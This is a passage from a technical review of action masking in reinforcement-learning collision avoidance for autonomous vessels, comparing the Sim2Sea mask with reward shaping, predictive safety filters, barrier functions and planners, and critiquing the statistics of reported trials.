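The policy gradient theorem applies to masked policies because, in any given situation, the mask either leaves a score as it is or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities change smoothly with the network's weights, as the theorem requires. The update therefore follows the gradient of the masked policy's expected reward, not the reward the same network would earn without a mask.

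For this to hold, the program must use the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to update the policy. Huang and Ontañón also tested a version that chose actions from the masked probabilities but updated the policy with the unmasked ones. The policy then changed much more from one update to the next. On the largest map they tested, this version needed 49 per cent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 per cent for correct masking. Cui and colleagues define a masked policy but do not state which probabilities they use in their PPO update.

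A masked policy can still learn about forbidden headings indirectly. The network uses the same weights in every situation, so learning from one situation also changes its scores in others. In the example above, the heading towards the obstacle is available until the last 56 metres, and the Sim2Sea reward includes penalties for coming too close to obstacles. The policy can therefore learn to turn away before the mask removes that heading.

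Huang and Ontañón tested how well policies trained with a mask perform without it. The policies played a simple strategy game in which a worker collects resources, and many commands are invalid because they select an empty square or an opponent's unit. They were trained on four map sizes, with four training runs for each size. A score of 40 meant that a policy had solved the task.

| Map size | Mask kept | Mask removed after training | Best result with penalties |
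|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 40.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 0.5 |

The policies still collected some resources without the mask, which Huang and Ontañón take as evidence that masked training produces useful behaviour. But on the largest map, about 150 of at most 200 commands in a game selected an invalid unit. The game ignored these commands, so each mistake wasted only a little time. A similar rate of mistakes would be far more dangerous at sea, where a ship that follows an unsafe heading for a few seconds may hit something.

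Cui and colleagues kept the mask when they ran their policy on their vessel. The experiment suggests that anyone who installs such a policy should keep the mask as part of the controller after training.

### Masking and reward shaping

The last column of the table shows results for the usual alternative to masking, a form of reward shaping. Huang and Ontañón left the invalid commands available and deducted points whenever the program used one, so the program had to try them to learn they were bad.

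Penalizing invalid commands hardly worked on large maps. Without the mask, which limited the units the program could select, a random choice on the 24 × 24 map picked a valid unit only about once in 290 attempts. The size of the penalty also mattered. On the smallest map, a deduction of 0.01 per invalid command led to a perfect score, but a deduction of 1 led to a score of zero. Huang and Ontañón attribute this to the large penalty discouraging exploration.

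A ship with eighteen headings has a much easier choice than an agent in the game. In the example at 50 metres, fifteen of the eighteen headings are permitted, so a random choice avoids the blocked ones 83 per cent of the time. The game results therefore do not show how much masking will help at sea.

For a direct comparison, Cui and colleagues trained a policy that used velocity obstacles in its reward instead of in a mask. When there was no collision risk, the reward penalised the policy for departing from a recommended heading calculated from the velocity obstacles. When there was a risk, the penalty grew as the chosen velocity moved deeper into the cone and as the time to collision fell.

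This penalty makes unsafe headings less likely as the policy learns, but it never removes them, because softmax gives every available heading a nonzero probability. The policy may also learn to take a risky shortcut if the reward for progress outweighs the penalty. A mask keeps blocked headings unavailable regardless of the reward.

Reward shaping has some advantages over the mask. The policy keeps what it has learned in its weights, so it can use it without running the geometric calculation. Penalties can also vary by degree, whereas the mask allows a heading that leads to a collision in 5.1 seconds and forbids one that leads to a collision in 4.9 seconds. A reward can favour passing behind another vessel over passing ahead, even when both headings are outside the cone. Sim2Sea combines the two methods.

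## Where the mask's assumptions fail, and filters with stronger guarantees

Cui and colleagues write that their mask offers "only partial protection" at sea, because a real vessel does not move in the straight lines that the mask's geometry assumes. The mask also assumes that other ships hold their course, sensor data is complete and at least one heading is free. Even when all these assumptions are true, the mask can permit a heading that breaks the COLREGs.

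### A turn that takes time

The mask tests each heading as if the boat were already on it. The first-order Nomoto model gives an idea of the error. The values here are illustrative: a time constant of 3 seconds, a fastest steady turning rate of 6 degrees a second, and a speed of 10 knots. Starting from a straight course, the heading changes in t seconds by

ψ(t) = 6 [t − 3(1 − e^(−t/3))] degrees.

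Suppose the policy orders a 60-degree turn to starboard. Five seconds later the boat has turned about 15 degrees and moved 2.6 metres sideways, not the 22 metres assumed in the mask's calculation. It has also moved about 25 metres forward, twice the assumed distance.

In the earlier example, a stationary obstacle with a combined radius of 30 metres lay 50 metres ahead, and the mask permitted a 60-degree turn. With these turning values, the boat would hit the obstacle 3.9 seconds after the order, having turned only 10 degrees.

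This boat has to begin a hard turn about 75 metres from the obstacle's centre to clear it. The mask doesn't block the heading straight towards the obstacle until the boat is about 56 metres away. By then no turn can prevent the collision, and the Sim2Sea policy cannot slow the boat down. Even a boat that reached its full turning rate at once would need 62 metres. A twin-jet boat may turn much faster than 6 degrees a second, in which case the mask could act in time. A well-trained policy may also turn before the mask intervenes, but that protection comes from the policy rather than the mask.

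The mask checks only the final heading, but the boat also has to pass through the headings in between. If an obstacle lies 30 degrees to starboard and the policy orders an 80-degree turn to starboard, the boat points straight at the obstacle partway through the turn.

### The price of a longer horizon

With a horizon of nine seconds instead of five, the mask would block the heading towards this obstacle at 76 metres, just early enough for a hard turn. But it would still permit a 20-degree turn, which is too small to clear the obstacle, because the collision would be 11 seconds away, beyond the horizon. A reliable warning therefore needs an even longer horizon, but near walls a longer horizon quickly blocks the remaining headings.

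The table is for a boat in the middle of a straight channel 100 metres wide. It shows how many of the eighteen headings would remain if the mask blocked only those that reach a wall within the horizon.

| Horizon | Distance covered | Headings left if one lies along the channel | Headings left if the channel lies midway between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 26 m | 18 | 18 |
| 10 s | 51 m | 14 | 16 |
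| 20 s | 103 m | 6 | 4 |
| 30 s | 154 m | 2 | 4 |
| 60 s | 309 m | 2 | 0 |

In the last case, the boat could follow the channel safely by alternating between headings 10 degrees to either side. The mask would forbid both headings because holding either one for a full minute would take the boat into a wall.

Larger safety margins have a similar drawback. Adding 20 metres to the obstacle's radius also makes the mask act at 76 metres. Applying the same margin to both sides of a breakwater opening narrows the opening by 40 metres, which would close a small harbour entrance.

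### Ships that alter course

A longer horizon also gives other ships more time to depart from the straight line the mask predicts. The turning yacht in the AIS example was 113 metres from its predicted position after 30 seconds, but would have been only 3.4 metres away after 5 seconds. Sim2Sea's short horizon limits this error but gives little warning.

*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested the constant-course assumption with simulated boats in Amsterdam canals. The planner is not learned. In one version, each boat's planner treated the other boats as holding course and speed for the next 10 seconds. With four boats, 18 of 60 runs ended in a collision or deadlock. In three other versions, the planner planned a joint manoeuvre for a boat and its neighbours, and all 180 runs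 succeeded.

With two boats, the constant-course version completed 190 of 200 runs but broke the traffic rules 59 times. In a quarter of the head-on runs, both boats turned to port when the rules required starboard. Every boat in these tests made the same wrong assumption at the same time, so the failure rate may not apply to one autonomous vessel among ships with human crews.

### Missing and misplaced obstacles

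The mask never blocks the heading towards a boat that the sensors have missed. Masking other headings can make a collision with that boat more likely, because the probability of the masked headings moves to those that remain. In the earlier example, the mask made each permitted heading four times as likely. If an undetected boat lay 40 degrees to starboard, the chance of steering towards it would rise from 10 to 40 per cent.

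A misplaced obstacle can be as dangerous as a missing one. Suppose the obstacle 50 metres ahead appears in the data 35 metres too far to port. Its nearest edge then seems to be 6 seconds away, so the mask blocks nothing. If the boat continues straight, it hits the real obstacle in 3.9 seconds.

Engineers can allow for position errors by enlarging the cone. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) expands the target's outline by the largest expected position error, then expands the velocity obstacle by the largest expected velocity error. For a combined radius of 30 metres and a target 100 metres away, a possible position error of 10 metres widens the cone's half-angle from 17.5 to 23.6 degrees. The method needs a reliable upper limit on the errors.

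### When no heading is left

Even with a five-second horizon, the mask can block all eighteen headings, for example when a boat is in the middle of a closed basin less than about 51 metres across. Cui and colleagues state no fallback for this case.

The formula for the cone's half-angle, arcsin(R/d), also has no value when the distance d is smaller than the combined radius R. If R includes a safety margin, a current could carry the boat inside that radius before the hulls touch. The program might then block every heading or ignore the obstacle, depending on how the programmers handled the error.

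If no velocity meets all the constraints, Patil and colleagues' planner falls back to a desired speed of zero. But a boat travelling at 10 knots would have to decelerate at about 0.5 m/s² to stop within the 26 metres that the Sim2Sea mask covers, and a stopped boat still drifts.

Their planner also limits how much the velocity can change in one step, but it applies this limit after choosing a safe velocity. A boat that starts inside the cone may therefore spend several steps there before reaching the chosen velocity, and the safety test does not cover the velocities in between.

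### A mask that follows the traffic rules

The Sim2Sea mask has no COLREGs test, so it would let a stand-on vessel change course when the rules require it to hold its course. Testing only the present positions and velocities isn't enough to check compliance, because a ship's duties depend on how an encounter develops over time.

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, built an action mask that tracks these duties. They wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language that can state, for example, that a ship in a persistent crossing encounter must turn to starboard within a set time. The program works out which rule applies and permits only the commands that obey it:

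- **Standing on.** The only permitted command is to hold course and speed.
- **Giving way.** The program searches manoeuvres of up to 200 seconds. It permits a turn if the ship changes course by at least 20 degrees in the first 40 seconds, stays clear of an enlarged outline of the target, and finishes off a collision course.
- **Emergency.** A separate controller takes over from the learned policy until the danger has passed.

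Krasowski and Althoff use a velocity obstacle to detect an ordinary collision course, but judge it "not sufficient" for detecting imminent danger. To detect that danger, the program calculates every position the target could reach in the next 180 seconds, given limits on its speed and acceleration. It signals an emergency if the own ship, holding its course and speed, could meet the target anywhere in that region.

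This removes the assumption that the target holds its course, but it produces a very large region. With an acceleration limit of 0.045 metres per second squared, a target can end up to 729 metres from where a constant course would have taken it. A region that large may be acceptable on the open sea, but a few of them could cover most of the harbour on Sim2Sea's 2,000-metre maps.

They trained ten policies of each kind and tested them on 600 simulated encounters:

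| Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Rule violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without COLREGs reward | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| PPO with COLREGs reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Mask during training and testing | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |
| No COLREGs reward, mask added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| COLREGs reward, mask added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |

Adding the mask after training kept the ship safe but roughly halved its chance of reaching the goal. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the mask put these policies in situations that were rare in training. In 49 less critical encounters based on recorded traffic off the US coast, the success rate fell by 5 percentage points or less. Lengthening the Sim2Sea horizon on a finished policy could also make the ship reach its goal less often, because the permitted headings would differ from those in training.

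The proof covers compliance with the formalised rules. No collisions occurred in the tests, but the proof does not guarantee that the ship will never collide, because the COLREGs don't define how to minimise risk in an emergency and so provide no standard for verifying the emergency controller.

The method also assumes one target ship, no static obstacles and perfect knowledge of the target's position and velocity. Krasowski and Althoff limit it to two vessels because the COLREGs can give a ship contradictory duties when a third is present. Their vessel model caps the turning rate but lets a 175-metre container ship reach that rate immediately, so it too omits the delay in the Nomoto example.

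### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter checks the policy's command against a model of the vessel's motion and changes it as little as possible. Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, placed one between a PPO policy and a simulated model ship. The policy proposes a command u_L, made up of a forward force and a turning moment. The filter then looks for a sequence of commands, starting with u₀, that minimises

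‖u₀ − u_L‖²

while the predicted ship obeys its equations of motion, stays within its speed and thrust limits, and keeps a safe distance from every known obstacle. Vaaler and colleagues weight the two parts of the command so that the filter prefers turning to slowing down. If the policy's command is already safe, the filter passes it on unchanged.

The prediction covers 25 seconds in half-second steps. The predicted path must also end in a *terminal safe set*, a set of states from which a known controller can keep the ship safe indefinitely. Without this condition, the filter can accept a path that leaves a fast ship clear of a wall after 25 seconds but unable to turn away in time.

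The filter accounts for the ship's inertia and for estimated forces from wind and current. Its theoretical guarantee depends on an accurate model and correct predictions of other ships' movements. The practical version weakens this guarantee further. Vaaler and colleagues proved the terminal condition for a simplified, linear model of the ship's dynamics. They also made the distance limits soft, so the filter can violate them for a penalty. The filter therefore always has a command to send, but the command may be unsafe.

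In 100 episodes on each of three artificial maps, the filtered policy never collided, while PPO alone avoided collisions in 98, 96 and 95 episodes. On three maps of the Norwegian coast with recorded traffic, the filtered policy collided three times in 300 episodes. In one of these collisions, a target ship turned towards the own ship at close range, although the filter had predicted that it would continue straight. The comparison with PPO favours the filter because only the filter received the positions and velocities of other ships. With only lidar, the filter did not prevent every collision with moving ships during training.

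Because the filter changes commands as little as possible, it tends to intervene only when the ship is already very close to the obstacle. A small error in the model could then cause a collision.

A policy can also come to depend on its filter. Vaaler and colleagues trained policies with the filter on and tested them with it off. A policy trained without penalties for danger or for triggering the filter avoided collisions in 23 per cent of episodes, while one trained with a penalty for triggering the filter avoided them in 94 per cent. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) describes a similar filter and a reward that changes when the filter interferes. A penalty for preferring masked headings might likewise make the Sim2Sea policy less dependent on its mask.

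### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly a vessel may approach danger. Engineers choose a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety, such as the distance to a breakwater minus a margin. The controller then permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α sets how cautious the controller is. With α at 0.2 per second, a boat 50 metres from the edge of the margin may close at up to 10 metres a second, and a boat 10 metres from it at up to 2. At 10 knots, the limit takes effect 25.7 metres from the edge, the same distance as the five-second mask covers. But the mask allows or forbids a whole heading, while the barrier condition tightens gradually as the boat gets closer.

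If the vessel starts in a safe state and can always carry out a command that meets the condition, h never becomes negative and the vessel stays safe. It is hard to find a function for which such a command always exists. In the example, a boat that reaches the limit at 10 knots would have to decelerate at about 1 m/s². If the boat cannot do that, h must also account for the room it needs to stop or turn. For moving obstacles, the guarantee also depends on knowing their motion.

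Vaaler and colleagues cite a controller by Thyri and colleagues that uses barrier functions to help marine vessels avoid hazards. That work supports using barrier functions on ships, but does not show how well they would work with a learned policy.

### Planning without a learned policy

Another option is to do without the policy. The planner of Trevisan and colleagues simulates 1,000 or 2,000 possible thruster sequences for each vessel over the next 10 seconds. It gives each combined plan k a cost S_k for collisions, broken rules and slow progress, then averages the commands with weights proportional to

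exp(−(S_k − S_min)/λ).

Plans with lower cost therefore get more weight, and λ sets how much more. The planner always includes a sample in which the vessel brakes, so it evaluates giving way even if its previous plan was to continue.

They also tested the planner outdoors on two boats 0.9 metres long. The boats met ten times head-on and ten times crossing, with no collisions or broken rules. But they travelled at no more than 0.3 metres a second. They also received each other's positions by WiFi and ran the same planner, so its assumptions about the other boat were largely correct. A human crew may not cooperate in this way.

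Removing the learned policy doesn't by itself make a system reliable. In the same simulated canals, an older optimisation-based planner succeeded in 52 of 100 head-on encounters and 74 of 100 crossings. Most failures were deadlocks, which Trevisan and colleagues attribute partly to a rule penalty that pushed the boats apart in narrow water.

### The case for the simple mask

The following comparison gives the protection each method offers if its assumptions hold, and the assumptions most likely to fail in a busy harbour.

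| Method | Protection | Assumptions likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sim2Sea mask | No chosen heading leads to a predicted collision within the horizon | Instant turns, complete data, at least one free heading |
| Enlarged velocity obstacle, Patil and colleagues | The chosen velocity is safe despite limited sensor errors | Known error limits, other ships hold course |
| Rule-based mask, Krasowski and Althoff | Commands obey the formalised rules | One target, open sea, perfect data |
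| Predictive filter, Vaaler and colleagues | The ship can remain safe beyond the 25-second prediction | Accurate ship model, other ships hold course |
| Control barrier function | The vessel never leaves the safe set | A command that meets the condition always exists |
| Joint planner, Trevisan and colleagues | No formal guarantee | Other vessels act on the same goals and rules |

The Sim2Sea mask is the weakest of these in several respects, but it can handle many ships and irregular coastlines together, which the rule-based mask cannot. It needs no coefficients for the vessel's motion, so errors in them can't affect its calculation. An engineer can also trace each blocked heading to a particular obstacle and time to collision, and check the result by hand.

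The mask also needs little computing power. Cui and colleagues had to keep their software light because their boat could supply only limited power and cooling to its computer, which had an ordinary desktop processor and a graphics card. That computer can easily check eighteen headings once a second.

Slower computation does not necessarily rule out the alternatives. Trevisan and colleagues' planner took an average of 0.21 seconds for five vessels on a recent Intel processor. That was too slow for their ten decisions a second but would fit easily into Sim2Sea's one-second cycle. Predicting further ahead or handling more traffic would take longer.

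Engineers could correct the turning error while keeping the mask simple. For each of the eighteen headings, the program could simulate the turn with a Nomoto model and check the resulting path against the obstacles. Simulating 15 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second would take 2,700 position updates per decision, which is little work for the onboard computer. A short turning trial with the real boat could supply the Nomoto model's two coefficients. Krasowski and Althoff's policies performed badly when the mask was added only after training, so the policy should train with the new mask from the start.

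## Simulation experiments on masked training

In simulation, Cui and colleagues compared their masked policy with two policies trained by reward shaping and with a velocity-obstacle controller that uses no learning. The masked policy did best on both of their maps, but they ran too few episodes to show how much of its lead comes from the mask.

### Results on the coastline and harbour maps

The coastline map, which includes fish farms, is the same size as the harbour map and also has three static and three moving obstacles. On both maps, the static obstacles stay in the same places, and the program draws a new size, speed, route and starting position for each moving obstacle in every episode. The vessel has 600 steps to reach its goal on the coastline map and 750 on the harbour map.

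Both reward-shaping policies received penalties in training when there was a risk of collision. One policy's penalties were based on velocity obstacles. The other's were based on the closest point of approach and were larger when that approach was nearer or earlier. This second policy also received a fixed bonus for any action that complied with the COLREGs.

Cui and colleagues trained each learned method three times from different random starting points. They selected the saved version with the best validation score, then ran ten test episodes per map.

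| Method | Success, coastline / harbour | Mean steps, coastline / harbour | "Unsafe actions" per step, coastline / harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim2Sea, with mask | 93% / 90% | 500 / 343 | 1.18 / 0.70 |
| Velocity-obstacle reward | 77% / 47% | 558 / 356 | 2.24 / 1.28 |
| COLREGs reward | 83% / 77% | 587 / 467 | 1.96 / 0.92 |
| Velocity-obstacle controller | 70% / 67% | 488 / 314 | 2.53 / 1.24 |

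The published figures do not separate collisions from runs that exceeded the step limit. This matters most for the COLREGs reward on the coastline map, where runs averaged 587 steps against a limit of 600. Some of those failures may have been slow passages rather than collisions, and a higher limit might have narrowed the gap.

The velocity-obstacle controller had the shortest runs but often failed. Cui and colleagues attribute the failures to its geometry, which ignores the vessel's dynamics and actuator delay. The mask uses the same geometry, but the policy that chooses among the permitted headings was trained with the simulated vessel's inertia and can account for it.

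Ding, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Collision Avoidance for Ships in Realistic Physical Environments*, also found a velocity-obstacle controller less safe than a learned policy with a memory of past observations. They tested both, and a learned policy without memory, in encounters based on the Imazu problems, a standard set of multi-ship test situations. The policy with memory followed the COLREGs most often. Ding and colleagues also list "lower minimum distances" among its advantages, which is puzzling because a lower minimum distance normally means a closer pass.

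### What "unsafe actions" counts

The last column of the table appears to count how many of the eighteen headings the mask would forbid at each step, whichever one the vessel chooses. It cannot count the unsafe actions the vessel took, because the vessel takes one action per step and every value for the coastline map is above 1. Cui and colleagues describe a fall in this number as a sign that the policy keeps the vessel in safer water, where the mask removes fewer headings.

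Sim2Sea's score of 0.70 in the harbour therefore means that the mask blocked about 4 per cent of headings on average. In the earlier example, the mask blocked three headings for a vessel 50 metres from a stationary obstacle. A vessel that spent 23 per cent of its steps in that position and the rest in open water would also score 0.70.

A low score shows that the vessel keeps its distance from hazards, but gives little information about how often it steers dangerously. The score also depends on the mask's predictions, which extend only to the safety horizon.

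### How much thirty runs can show

All eight success rates match whole numbers of successes out of 30. For example, 93 per cent is 28 of 30 and 47 per cent is 14 of 30. The learned methods' rates therefore probably combine ten runs from each of three trained policies. That explanation doesn't apply to the velocity-obstacle controller, which isn't trained. Cui and colleagues state that they tested it in ten runs, but its 67 per cent success rate is impossible with ten runs and matches 20 successes in 30.

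If each rate comes from 30 runs, Sim2Sea had 28 successes on the coastline map, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 79 to 98 per cent. The COLREGs reward had 25 successes, which is compatible with about 66 to 93 per cent. The ranges overlap, but this does not rule out a real difference.

Fisher's exact test compares two success rates directly. It gives the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two methods were equally good:

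| Sim2Sea compared with | Coastline | Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity-obstacle reward | 15% | 0.06% |
| COLREGs reward | 42% | 30% |
| Velocity-obstacle controller | 4% | 6% |

Only the difference between Sim2Sea and the velocity-obstacle reward in the harbour is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even with the two maps combined, Sim2Sea succeeded in 55 of 60 runs and the COLREGs reward in 48, a gap that would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

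Even these probabilities overstate the evidence, because the test treats all 30 runs as independent, although runs by the same policy share its strengths and faults. The velocity-obstacle reward's 14 successes in the harbour could come from two policies that succeeded seven times each and a third that never reached the goal. The result would then reflect one failed training run more than a general weakness of reward shaping. Publishing each policy's results separately would show whether this happened.

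The methods may also differ in more than the mask. Cui and colleagues gave them the same simulator, observations, actions and amount of training, but do not say whether the two reward-shaping policies used the same network as Sim2Sea. If those policies used a simpler network, part of the gap comes from that difference.

Sim2Sea failed in 2 of 30 runs on the coastline map and 3 of 30 in the harbour, even though the mask was on and the policy had trained on those maps. With so few runs, its true failure rate in the harbour could be from about 3 to 26 per cent. Some failures could be collisions, caused by slow turns or by moving obstacles that changed course at a waypoint, and others could be runs that took too long.

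### Removing the mask, the image or the history

Cui and colleagues trained versions of Sim2Sea with one part removed, which give a cleaner test of the mask. One version calculated the mask but did not apply it, so the policy could choose any heading. Another lacked the overhead image, and a third received only the current observation instead of a series of recent ones. They trained each version three times on each map.

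The complete policy earned higher rewards than any of these versions, settled in fewer training iterations, and gave more consistent results across training runs. Cui and colleagues present these results as training curves, without final values or success rates for the reduced versions. Higher reward does not always mean fewer collisions, because the reward also depends on speed and distance from obstacles.

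They also write that the mask roughly halves the number of training steps needed for convergence. They give no step counts and do not define convergence, and the size of the saving can depend heavily on the definition. Suppose a masked policy reaches 80 per cent of its final reward after 100 iterations and 95 per cent after 400, while an unmasked policy takes 200 and 450. The mask then cuts training time by half at the 80 per cent threshold but by only 11 per cent at the 95 per cent threshold.

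The curves also combine two effects of the mask. It prevents some collisions before the policy has learned anything, which raises the reward from the first episode. It may also help the policy learn to steer better. Researchers could separate these effects by training policies with and without the mask, then testing each policy with and without it. Cui and colleagues do not report such a test. When Krasowski and Althoff added their rule-based mask to already trained policies, it prevented every collision but roughly halved the number of arrivals.

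### Why penalties can slow learning

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation for faster learning with a mask. When an action turns out badly, training lowers its probability in that situation. Because situations share the network's weights, the probability also falls in similar ones that the program has not yet reached, including those where the action is needed. For a simplified network, they prove that the action's probability at such a place is at most

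e^(−K) / n,

where n is the number of actions and K is the suppression built up over all updates so far.

They observed this in Craftax, a game in which the player explores a dungeon and makes tools. One of its 43 actions is to go down a staircase, which works only when the player is at one. At the start of training, the program chose this action at a staircase with a probability of about 2.3 per cent. Without a mask, that probability fell below 0.01 per cent within 50 million frames of training, and the program could not reach deeper floors until it relearned the action. With a mask, the probability stayed at about 50 per cent or more.

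A breakwater opening could cause a similar problem. The heading that takes a vessel through the gap leads into the wall almost everywhere else along the breakwater, so a policy that learns from penalties may come to avoid that heading near the wall before it has found the gap. This would fit the results for the velocity-obstacle reward, where success fell from 77 per cent on the coastline to 47 per cent in the harbour. But success with the COLREGs reward fell only from 83 to 77 per cent, so the explanation is a guess until somebody tracks the probability of that heading during training.

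The measured savings in training time are smaller than the one claimed for Sim2Sea. In experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues, one type of network reached a set score after 63 per cent of the training frames with the mask and 84 per cent without it, a saving of a quarter. Another type took 16 per cent with the mask and 29 per cent without it, a saving of 45 per cent. The mask made less difference to final scores. The first network scored 45.6 in Craftax with the mask and 43.9 without it, and in a simpler version of the game the score with the mask was slightly lower.

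Masks probably matter more in these games than at sea. In Craftax, most actions are impossible at any given moment, and early in training the unmasked program chose a possible one less than 15 per cent of the time. The Sim2Sea mask blocked only about one heading in eighteen in the tests. But an impossible command in a game usually just wastes a turn, while taking a heading at sea that the mask would have blocked may end the episode in a collision.

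When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask after training, the first network's Craftax score fell from 45.6 to −0.9. They prevented most of this loss by training the network to predict which actions were possible and using its predictions as a substitute mask, with which it scored 43.2. A ship has less need for a substitute because its computer can recalculate the geometric mask at every step.

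### Could a larger penalty do the same job?

In *VAM* (2026), a study of masking in chess, a run ends with a fixed penalty whenever the program chooses a forbidden action. In theory, as the penalty grows without limit, the best possible policy gives forbidden actions a probability of zero, exactly as a mask does.

Training still has to find that policy, and a large penalty can make this harder. In Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, raising the penalty for an invalid command from 0.01 to 1 reduced a perfect score to zero. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) calls penalties "fundamentally flawed" as a way of learning which actions are allowed. It argues that they make it harder to learn that an action is forbidden, because they mix this fixed fact with a reward that varies by chance.

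This argument is strongest when the rules define exactly which actions are allowed, as in chess. A ship's mask relies on a forecast, and some of the headings it forbids are safe, such as one the ship would follow along a channel for only a few seconds before turning. Unlike a policy trained with penalties, a masked policy cannot try such a heading and learn that it is beneficial.

The size of a penalty also determines which risks are worth taking. Lesy and colleagues gave their ferry 500 points for reaching the final goal and deducted 100 for a collision. If p is the chance of success and we ignore points earned along the way, an attempt is worth

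500p − 100(1 − p),

which is positive whenever p is above one sixth. If the alternative earns nothing, the ferry gains by attempting a passage that ends in a collision four times out of five. This may have contributed to its 42.8 per cent collision rate, although Lesy and colleagues blame obstacles that appeared too close to avoid.

### Docking and other maritime tasks

Few maritime experiments compare a mask directly with penalties. In *Auto-Docking for Leisure Boats Using Deep Reinforcement Learning With Action Masking*, Seo trained a simulated leisure boat to dock from different positions and headings. PPO suited the task better than the two other learning algorithms tested. Seo then added a mask to block actions that would take the boat away from its berth or into an obstacle.

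The masked policy adapted better to new starting positions and headings than guidance laws based on polynomial curves. Sim2Sea also outperformed a conventional controller. But this comparison is between a learned policy and a fixed formula, and the abstract gives no result for PPO without the mask, so it doesn't show how much the mask contributed. The abstract also gives no success rates. Besides preventing collisions, the mask blocks movement away from the berth, which steers the boat towards its goal but could also stop it from backing off to line up again after a poor approach.

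*Coverage Path Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* also compares masked PPO with conventional methods. The masked policy completed searches in the fewest moves in every environment tested. Its advantage was large over sailing parallel tracks, but smaller or unclear over an expanding square. These results also support combining learning with a mask, but they do not show how much the mask itself contributed.

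*COLERGs-constrained safe reinforcement learning for realising MASS's risk-informed collision avoidance decision making* (2024) builds the traffic rules into training as constraints. It reports a 91.3 per cent success rate in avoiding collisions. This is close to Sim2Sea's success rates, but it was measured during training and on different encounters. The paper also reports that the method's search efficiency was 40 per cent higher than a standard learning algorithm's and 12 per cent higher than that of constrained policy optimisation, which maximises reward while limiting expected safety costs.

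### Protection during training and protection afterwards

Research on other vehicles and robots supports training with a safety filter switched on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) cites earlier findings that a filter reduces the training needed, because the agent explores only safe situations, and sometimes improves the final policy. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) compared nine ways of training agents to avoid one another. The versions trained with a filter beat their counterparts trained without one on every measure.

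If a filter replaces many different commands from the policy with the same safe one, they all have the same result, and the policy cannot learn which was best. A mask avoids this problem. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), which uses a filter, addresses it with a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction. Like the penalty that Vaaler and colleagues used, it also makes the policy safer when the filter is absent.

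Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) found in a far larger test, reported in *JaxNaviSim*, that protection added after training can also work well. They trained policies to imitate ship movements recorded by AIS in the Singapore Strait. In each test episode, a policy steered one ship to its anchorage or out of the area while surrounding ships followed their recorded tracks. They trained three policies for each of four anchorage areas, the largest of which had 7,600 test episodes.

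The imitation policies reached their goals in 78 to 93 per cent of episodes but collided in 20 to 45 per cent. A collision does not end an episode in this simulator, so a ship can collide and still reach its goal. In the area with the most collisions, the ship must have done both in at least 38 per cent of episodes. Sim2Sea counts any collision as a failure, so its success rates are a stricter measure than these goal-reaching rates.

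Pham and colleagues then tried further reinforcement learning. Two of the methods raised the share of goals reached by 1.7 to 8.1 percentage points, but their collision rates stayed within 1.4 points of the original policies', even though the simulator's reward penalized collisions and passing too close. This is consistent with Sim2Sea's finding that penalties alone are weak protection against collisions, although both methods kept the new policy close to the old one, which limited how much it could improve.

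Adding a safety layer to the trained imitation policies made a much larger difference. The layer predicts the paths of nearby ships at constant course and speed, and checks whether the policy's planned movements would make the hulls overlap. If so, it searches a small set of turns, slowdowns and movements towards the goal for safe alternatives, and picks the one that makes the most progress.

The layer cut the collision rate to between 1.1 and 3.4 per cent and changed the goal-reaching rate by between −0.5 and +3.8 percentage points. A policy can therefore gain most of the protection without training with the layer. The results may differ from Krasowski and Althoff's because their mask requires specific manoeuvres under the COLREGs, whereas this layer usually leaves a safe plan unchanged.

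Avoiding collisions is easier for the layer in the simulator than it would be at sea. The simulator moves each ship by the commanded distance and angle within loose limits, without modelling how slowly a large ship accelerates or turns. Most nearby ships were also at anchor, and predicting a constant speed for an anchored ship is nearly always right. In the largest area, the layer removed 98 per cent of collisions with anchored ships but only 76 per cent of those with moving ships.

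The layer also needs accurate positions. When Pham and colleagues added independent random errors of 10 metres or more to the positions at each step, the layer no longer reduced collisions.

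## Zero-shot trials on full-size vessels

Cui and colleagues ran their policies on a 17-ton unmanned vessel without further training and reported smooth, collision-free navigation in congested open water. The vessel, the water and some of the traffic were real, but the coastline and fixed obstacles existed only in the vessel's software.

### How the trial worked

The twin-jet vessel, which can reach 32 knots, kept to 10 knots. The policy chose a heading each second, and the PID controller carried it out. A qualified operator in the cabin watched a chart display and camera images, and could take manual control at any moment.

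At the start of each run, the software set the vessel's position to the same fixed point on the training map. It then placed the map's coastline and static obstacles around the vessel and added real vessels from AIS.

Virtual obstacles are a sensible way to test a policy that may fail. The vessel can run into a virtual breakwater without damage, and its track still shows how a real hull responds to the policy's commands. But these tests leave out the effects of a real breakwater, which shelters the water behind it, changes the current at its opening and returns radar echoes.

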